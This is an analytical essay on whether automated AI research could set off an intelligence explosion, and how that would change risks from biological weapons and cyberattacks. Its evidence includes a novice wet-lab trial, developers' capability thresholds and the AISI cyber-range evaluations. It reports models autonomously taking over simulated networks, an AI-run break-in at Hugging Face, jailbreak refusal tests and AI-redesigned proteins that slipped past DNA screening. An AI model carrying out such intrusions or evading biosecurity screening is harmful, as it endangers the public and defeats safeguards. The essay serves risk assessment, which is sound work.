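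More capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could in principle sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone could not. But it is slower, and it depends on electricity, capital and public consent. They note that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Data and tasks that resist automation

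AI companies have relied heavily on internet text to train their models, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided this limit by having models attempt problems and learn from their successes. Better filtering of internet text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new practice problems for a long time.

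Tasks that are hard to automate can slow overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total falls by almost half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which could look like the start of an explosion while it lasts. Some tasks also have limited room for improvement. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

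*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that such friction will prevail. It accepts that AI models will become central to AI development and that large social changes are coming, but expects repetition and waste to grow as companies add agents and computing power, and progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Chan and colleagues, however, cite theoretical work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the tasks that remain, though neither side has much data on which tasks those will be.

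### The time each round takes

Adding researchers doesn't make a three-month training run finish sooner. Ord calls the time needed for one cycle of AI improvement the *generation time* and thinks most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

He illustrates its importance with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers, they take one year to double it again, then six months, and so on. The model predicts infinite speed after four years. This happens only because the rounds keep getting shorter. If every round took at least a week, at most about 200 would fit into four years, and progress would remain finite however much each round added.

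Ord doubts that each round of improvement can become arbitrarily short. An AI system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but a better training process takes months and new chip-making technology takes decades. The quick rounds would soon run out of improvements to make if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines replaced people, hold steady at a much faster rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

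In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than a long training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. One run could still deliver several doublings at once, developers can improve a model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten the runs. But a model can't do much to improve its successor until it is ready for use, so gains would compound less often than the equation assumes.

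Such a limit would not make automated research safe. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year. For someone worried about developing vaccines or patching power grids in time, this might be almost as bad as an intelligence explosion.

### What the measurements show

Most available measurements come from the AI companies themselves, and many describe how much work AI does rather than how much it speeds up research. Anthropic, for example, reports that AI writes over 80% of its approved code and does 26% of its research and development work. If AI does a quarter of the work but the remaining work was what limited the pace, research may barely speed up.

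Estimates of productivity vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 reported that it made them about four times as productive.
- Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.
- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
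- A 2025 study of experienced open-source programmers found that AI tools made them less productive.

The self-reports are probably too high, and lines of code are a poor measure of scientific progress. But the trend is clearly upward. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company finds the work valuable.

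AI systems also seem to be getting better at deciding what to do next. In a comparison Anthropic published, Claude models released in 2025 made better research decisions than people about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On well-defined optimisation problems, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours. They do much worse at complicated debugging, and researchers who gave AI systems whole research projects found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that a system that designs and develops its own successor without help "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", but adds that this is not inevitable and has not happened yet.

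To find out whether the loop is already self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies an *r* of about 1. At that value, progress accelerates if doubling software efficiency more than doubles research effort. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score, so for progress to accelerate, each point has to raise research effort by more than roughly 15%.

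Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent. If research became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain was about 9% per point, or about 4% if productivity only doubled. Reaching the threshold would have required research to become about ten times as productive over those 16 points. The authors conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, though they expect the gain per point to be rising.

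This conclusion is fragile. The calculation uses an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper cites another estimate of ten times. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's figures imply. But research effort has probably grown faster recently than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

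AI could also speed up research a great deal without meeting this condition. A company might double its pace of research once and then get no faster. Self-sustaining acceleration depends on how much the next improvement adds to the pace, whereas the threshold that Anthropic reportedly told investors it had met in November concerns how much faster progress already is.

Forecasts of AI progress differ. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029, and a group of skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete and estimate that AI could complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. Ord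 notes that the longest tasks used to measure this trend take humans only 16 hours, so the extrapolation goes far beyond what the test can measure.

### Why progress would be uneven

Models learn best from their own successful attempts when a computer can easily check the answer, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a formal proof. AI research has many such tasks, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether the resulting model improves. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on feedback from the physical world, which is slower, noisier and more expensive.

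Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI systems could become superhuman at making training more efficient, and make themselves still better at it, while improving much more slowly at everything else. They consider this more likely in the near term than faster progress in every ability. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Either slow adoption or missing abilities could explain that result.

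Ord similarly thinks that even with unlimited computing power, current methods might not produce systems that do well in fields where nobody can rate the answers automatically. Some measures of AI progress could therefore rise sharply while other abilities barely improve.

The imbalance may extend to safety research. Lermen argues that making AI more capable is easier to automate than making it reliably do what people want, because properties such as honesty are hard to define and score. If so, automated research would advance dangerous abilities faster than the methods for controlling the systems that have them.

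Progress in easily checked fields can spill over into others. An AI system that searches for more efficient algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, which would help in biology as much as in programming. Lermen also cites an experiment in which openly available models became more capable in dangerous chemistry after training on harmless-looking chemistry answers from a better-protected model. Such spillovers could narrow the gap between fields, but nobody has measured by how much.

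Automated research would probably speed up AI progress by a different amount for each of the three risks. A computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked, and AI improves fastest with this kind of feedback. A laboratory may need weeks to find out whether a biological design works, and the results of a political strategy may remain ambiguous for years. If a company made its AI research ten times as fast, its models might improve almost ten times as fast at hacking but only twice as fast at biology.

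## From faster AI progress to biological weapons

Faster AI progress makes a biological attack more likely only if it helps someone do the work an attack requires. That work has five broad stages: knowledge and planning, design, laboratory work, production and release. AI systems can help most with the first two, which people do largely on paper or a computer. Materials, equipment and practice determine how fast the later stages go.

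| Stage | What a more capable AI system could speed up | What would still take materials, skill or time |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and planning | Finding, explaining and combining published science | Telling good advice from bad |
| Design | Proposing and comparing candidates on a computer | Experiments to learn whether a design works |
| Laboratory work | Troubleshooting and running automated equipment | Manual skill, and the time living material takes to grow |
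| Production | Organising the work | Equipment, supplies and secrecy |
| Release | Little beyond planning | Everything that happens on the spot |

Suppose planning and design take six months and the physical stages take eighteen. An AI system that makes planning and design ten times as fast only shortens the project from 24 months to just under 19.

AI advice can greatly increase an amateur's chance of making a biological weapon, even if the laboratory work stays as hard as before. Suppose an amateur has a 10% chance of arriving at a sound plan and then a 5% chance of carrying it out, which makes 0.5% overall. If AI advice raises the chance of a sound plan to 80%, the overall chance becomes 4%, eight times as high. Even perfect advice could not raise it above 5%, so beyond that point better AI adds to the danger only if it also makes the physical work easier.

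### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Both groups worked on five tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

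Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

Other results were more favourable to the AI group. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks, and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have had no effect or even made success less likely.

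These gains don't simply multiply from task to task. For the three core tasks together, the same analysis gives a factor of about 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Even at the top of that range, only about one novice in six would have completed the sequence, working in a laboratory that others had stocked.

However, the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

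The reasons people failed suggest which obstacles faster AI progress would remove. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing the right materials. A beginner would struggle to notice such mistakes. Later models probably make fewer of them, and Hong and colleagues mention a newer system built for biology that makes fewer. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the people who used AI most did no better at growing cells. Some skills may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading even a good answer.

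Researchers call this practical know-how *tacit knowledge*, and they disagree about how much protection it gives. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. A single success can't show how many people would fail, and his work involved chemistry rather than biology. But the trial gives their argument some support, because more than half of the internet group managed to grow the cells. This was surprising because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor.

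The trial was easier than real life in some ways. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, couldn't study at home and used models that are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

The multiplier argument depends on how fast uplift grows as models improve, so even a perfect result for mid-2025 models would not settle it. Researchers would have to run the same trial on successive generations of models to measure that growth.

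### From laboratory skill to the risk of an outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* that the median participant expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

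The participants also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

They then imagined a new trial in which AI helped much more. If 25% of the AI group succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. If half the AI group succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. So a fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double the estimated risk. One likely reason is that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. Another is that the question covers accidents and the work of trained scientists, which depend little on how well novices perform. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the American COVID response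 under President Biden, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme.

The participants expected uplift to grow slowly. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If they are right, compressing those four years of progress into one would bring forward a gain of only four percentage points. But their earlier forecasts were too high, and these may be too low. Parry and colleagues note that AI systems' test scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. The forecasts are also for calendar years, so they combine the effects of better models and of people getting better at using them.

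In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, another, more worrying survey by the institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase is based largely on what models can do in tests. But Hong and colleagues chose their models for their strong scores on biology tests, and those scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help beginners. I therefore don't treat the increase as a measurement.

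 It is an informed guess about how test performance would carry over to the physical world.

Such estimates also depend on safeguards. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the panel of 272 experts that rated power centralization among the most severe risks also gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm by 2030. Without efforts to reduce the risk, they put the chance above 20%, so they expect those efforts to cut it by at least two-fifths. Their 12% is higher than the roughly 7% that an annual risk of 1.5% implies over five years, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the panel's category includes other weapons and counts $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe even if few people die.

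### Known weapons and new ones

The trial is about novices repeating existing work, but Anthropic's thresholds also cover experts trying to make something new. A model has *CB-1* capabilities (for "chemical and biological") if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches *CB-2* if it could replace the expert talent whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

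Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It made the same CB-1 and CB-2 judgments about Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, again found that the company's most capable model fell short of CB-2, but held this view "with some uncertainty".

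The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the trial, because it concerns newer models and because a model can meaningfully help people who still fail in the end. The judgement is also less certain than it may sound. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the June release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use Mythos 5 to develop such weapons. A company can reasonably apply safeguards before it is sure that a model needs them.

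The CB-2 judgement depends partly on how the threshold is worded. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier definition focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current one requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model that significantly helps well-resourced attackers seems closer to the old definition than to the new one.

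An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticises the evidence. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model may be more capable than the test showed. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological findings.

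The reviewers add that slow tests based on expert judgement may become impractical as AI progress accelerates. If a company produced a much better model every month, a panel that needed two months to assess each model would always be reporting on one the company had already replaced. Automated research could then raise the biological risk by making the thresholds harder to apply in time.

An intelligence explosion would probably increase the danger from new biological weapons more than from known ones. Models already give some help with known weapons, and many of the remaining obstacles are physical. Anthropic considers rare expertise the limiting factor for new weapons, and an intelligence explosion could make that expertise plentiful. A company that could run millions of AI researchers could presumably also run many AI virologists, if the models' abilities carried over to biology.

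Someone who makes a new biological weapon has to find out by experiment whether it works, rather than relying on other people's results as someone copying a known weapon can. Experiments are the part of the work that AI speeds up least. The people who gain most from AI help with new weapons would therefore probably be those who already have laboratories, money and trained staff, such as governments. Help with known weapons matters because it could add many more people to the small number who can now attempt an attack.

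### Specialised biological models

General AI models learn mainly from text and code, while specialised biological models learn from data such as genetic sequences. Scientists use the biological models to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. Many of these models are open, so anyone can download and use them without supervision. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI and biological weapons in August 2026, says open tools and data worry her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access. She also thinks AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

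Researchers at Stanford recently used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill bacteria, which could lead to new medical treatments. But Axios reports that such research still takes a huge amount of manual lab work, and that a virus that infects bacteria is many steps away from one that infects people.

General AI research can improve specialised models. Better training methods may carry over, and AI systems that program well can help biologists build and adjust their models. But neither supplies missing measurements, and *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's review of trends, lists data as a bottleneck. If laboratory measurements take half the time needed to improve a biological model, even instantaneous computer work would only double the pace.

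Laboratory automation could loosen this limit. According to NTI, automated laboratories that take orders over the internet already let people run experiments without years of hands-on training, and research might proceed without human involvement within a decade. Such laboratories would supply data faster and replace some of the manual skill that the novices in the trial lacked. They would also remove a safeguard, because no technician would be there to notice that an experiment looked dangerous.

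General AI progress may do more to expand who can use specialised biological models than to improve the models themselves. An AI agent can choose a biological tool, run it and interpret the results for someone who could do none of this alone. These tasks depend on programming and reasoning, which automated research would probably improve quickly. An open biological model could therefore become more dangerous as the agents that operate it improve, even if the model stays the same.

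In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic doesn't offer this ability to everyone in its most capable public model, but it gives vetted life scientists a version with fewer restrictions.

Restrictions of this kind work only while comparable models remain under someone's control. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open general models lag the best closed ones by about four months. If the same lag applies to biology, a dangerous ability could be available without enforceable safeguards within months of first appearing. Automated research might lengthen the lag if the developers of open models couldn't automate their work as fully as the leading companies. A longer lag would not help if the leading companies published their own models.

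Guerra proposes tiered access, which would still let legitimate scientists use the data most open to misuse. Stricter limits would slow the search for medicines, and no one can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Attack and defence in biology

AI would help the people who defend against biological attacks as well as those who plan them. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises a RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues that asks which side biology favours. They identify five differences between attack and defence, and four of them favour the attacker:

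- A pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself, whereas people have to discover, test, approve, make and distribute a vaccine.
- An attack costs far less than the vaccines, stockpiles and staff needed to defend against it, and the defender has to keep paying.
- An attacker can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and many possible variants, as well as the time and place. The defender has to prepare for all of them.
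- An attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, but one failure of the defence could be catastrophic.

Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and knowledge. This is the one of the five advantages that AI progress could change most directly. If capable models spread widely, attackers gain expertise that only large institutions used to have. The defenders' advantage could instead grow if they get the best models first and use them well.

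When AI progress is fast, the length of the exposure window depends almost entirely on the work that AI can't accelerate. Chan and colleagues note that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, which leaves making and giving the vaccines as the slow part.

Suppose that designing a vaccine takes two months and everything else takes ten. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the vaccine arrives after a little over ten months instead of twelve. The eight weeks saved could matter a great deal if masks, ventilation and other measures slow the outbreak until infections double only every two months. The vaccine would then arrive after little more than half as many infections. If infections double every week, the vaccine comes far too late in either case.

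Newer vaccines may shift the balance somewhat towards defence. War on the Rocks (2026), a publication on defence and strategy, argues that mRNA technology makes attacks less attractive because a factory can switch to a new vaccine by changing only the genetic sequence it uses. Attackers can no longer count on having months before a countermeasure appears. But the same article calls detection and delivery harder problems. People may carry an infection for days or weeks before anyone recognises an attack.

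According to *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also sees an asymmetry between attack and defence in biology, but thinks future technology could conceivably shift the balance towards defence. Companies have begun to work on defence, including OpenAI, which has a programme called Rosalind Biodefense, and Google DeepMind, which has announced one to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. AI could, for example, flag unusual patterns of disease across human, animal and plant health records, though the benefit would depend on how quickly health services acted on the warning.

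### Defences that people can prepare early

Critics of the multiplier argument can reply that governments can screen DNA orders, watch for outbreaks and fill stockpiles now, before a new pathogen appears and at a pace that doesn't depend on AI. The RAND report that Guerra led recommends nine measures of this broad kind to control access to sensitive information and materials, detect misuse early, and deter attackers. Axios notes that the report treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack achieves less if a country can contain it.

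The reply works better for some defences than for others. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against known dangers, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes research from late 2025 in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. Better AI can improve screening too, and companies can update software without manufacturing anything. But screening has to keep pace with AI design, so faster AI progress makes it harder to rely on older systems.

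Stockpiles and surveillance have a similar weakness. War on the Rocks warns that attackers can now design threats to evade surveillance built for natural pathogens and to defeat the treatments a country has stockpiled. Stockpiled drugs are therefore more useful against known weapons, which novices might copy, than against new ones that an intelligence explosion might make possible sooner.

Defences that work against almost any pathogen avoid this problem. Turner's examples include disinfecting air and surfaces. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks for physical measures that could protect civilians against especially challenging biological threats. Clean air protects people whether a pathogen is natural, copied or newly designed, and nobody has to identify the pathogen first.

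Even these defences have to be ready in time. Equipping a country's important buildings takes years of construction. A programme on track to finish before a new kind of weapon is developed could finish too late if automated research doubled the pace of dangerous biology. A government could still finish in time by spending more to build faster.

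## From faster AI progress to cyberattacks

Of the three risks, cyberattacks have the most in common with AI research. Both consist largely of writing, running and debugging code, and a computer can check the results within minutes. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) points out that an attacker needs only a laptop and rented computing power, whereas making a biological weapon requires a laboratory.

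Hacking ability could rise quickly even without automated research, because customers pay for models that program well. Knowing when this ability began to grow, and how fast it has grown, helps in judging how much automated research contributes.

### How fast hacking ability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Each task involves finding and exploiting a weakness in a small, self-contained system. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, which AISI measured for over a third of the tasks and took from expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

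In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, the length grows almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

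The test is also becoming too easy to answer that question. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep the models comparable. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length. The earlier trend is more reliable, since leaving out any single model moves the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

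Automated research probably did not start this trend. AISI measures it from late 2024, when reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, first arrived, and AI still wrote very little of Anthropic's code in early 2025. METR also measured almost the same pace in software engineering generally, with task length doubling every 4.2 months. We would expect this if models get better at hacking mainly because they get better at programming.

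Automated research may have contributed more in 2026, when AI took over much more of the work and its hacking ability rose above the trend. But people also made training runs larger and designed better practice problems over the same period, and AISI's figures can't separate these causes.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A real attack can require dozens of steps across many computers. To test whether models can carry out such attacks, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that end in control of the whole network, and AISI thinks a human would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude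 Opus 4.6.

A newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Both versions had the same name, but a safety test of one may be a poor guide to the next.

These ranges are easier than most real targets. The model starts with access to the network, nobody watches for intruders, and many common security tools are missing. The model is also not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

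AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity authority, helped review the range's design. The network has stronger protections, and AISI did not plant a way to compromise it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

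AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Given a goal but no hints, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AI research follows the same cycle of idea, experiment and revision, so the skills needed for cyberattacks and AI research may now overlap in more than programming.

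Attacks of this kind are also getting cheaper. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The cost of the same attack fell by about 60% between the two releases.

The test still leaves out much of what a real attacker could face. The network had automated protection but no security staff. It was small, with no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked recent updates. AISI had switched off one of the standard protections in Windows, as well as the models' safeguards against misuse. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without breaking into the outer ones, though the models still had no passwords.

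AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because larger budgets and better tools could improve them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warns that they don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

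### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its framework. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

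In early August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since a model may have read about those flaws during training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

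This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems, because a browser and an operating system are only two kinds of target. OpenAI was also judging its own model. Zero Energy gives some independent support for the second condition, because AISI gave the models only a goal and they reached it without help. However, the router error let them skip part of the work.

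AI models have already used such abilities against real systems. OpenAI's models planned and carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face by themselves, according to Fortune (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. However, "AI-assisted" can mean that AI ran the whole attack or only that it wrote a convincing email.

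Attackers who use a public model also have to get past its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also uses automatic monitoring for requests that get through. AISI's results therefore show the models' capabilities, not what any customer could do with them.

### Quick repairs and slow installation

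Defenders can also use AI to find and repair software flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems built by seven teams searched software in which the organisers had planted 70 flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown* reports that the systems found 54 of the flaws (77%) and repaired 43, at about $152 per repair. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37%. Current models would probably do better than those used in the final.

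A repair protects nobody until people install it. Murphy and Stone argue that writing repairs is not what holds most defenders back. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says 96.9% of the flaws it reported to developers were fixed before its deadline for making them public, usually 90 days. But many attacks succeed long after a repair is available. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

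The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and caused over $4 billion in losses. It began two months after Microsoft released a patch, so an organisation that took six weeks to install it was safe. If the attackers had needed one day instead of two months, the same organisation would have been exposed for almost six weeks, however quickly Microsoft had written the patch.

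AI has already begun to shorten the time attackers need to exploit published flaws. While building a test for AI models, one of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to turn several such flaws into working attacks within hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours, not days.

The delays often have little to do with technology. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax installed an important security update within days of learning about it, but missed one old application. Two months later, attackers broke in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the break-in. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a complete list of the company's software, but Equifax hadn't done either in time. AI could probably have compiled the list, but someone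 would still have had to approve the project, pay for it and connect the AI to the company's systems.

Murphy and Stone call companies like this "trailing-edge organisations", as opposed to companies such as Google, which spend heavily on security and can change their systems quickly. Most companies are trailing-edge, and many have escaped attack despite weak security because skilled attackers are scarce and a minor target isn't worth their time. Suppose that breaking into a small firm earns an attacker $2,000 on average but takes $10,000 of skilled labour, so nobody tries. If an AI system can do it for $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's security is no worse.

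AI may also make attackers harder to catch. Investigators often identify attackers by their working habits and the tools they reuse, which an AI system may not share. Murphy and Stone therefore expect more people to risk an attack.

Most of these attacks need not be very advanced. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, expects AI to cause a steep rise in incidents by finding and exploiting long-tolerated weaknesses at scale, rather than through new kinds of attack. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing emails and misused accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Cheaper versions of existing models could therefore do considerable harm even if the best models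 stopped improving.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

In 2019, the political scientists Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe analysed what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more in finding software flaws. According to Murphy and Stone's summary, the extra investment helps attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. When investment is low, both sides have examined little of the software and have usually found different flaws. But any fixed piece of software has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

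A made-up example shows the effect. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and whether attackers find a given flaw doesn't depend on whether defenders find it. Defenders repair every flaw they find. The table shows how many flaws attackers know about and can still use.

| Share of flaws attackers find | Usable flaws if defenders find the same share | Usable flaws if defenders find only 10% |
|---|---|---|
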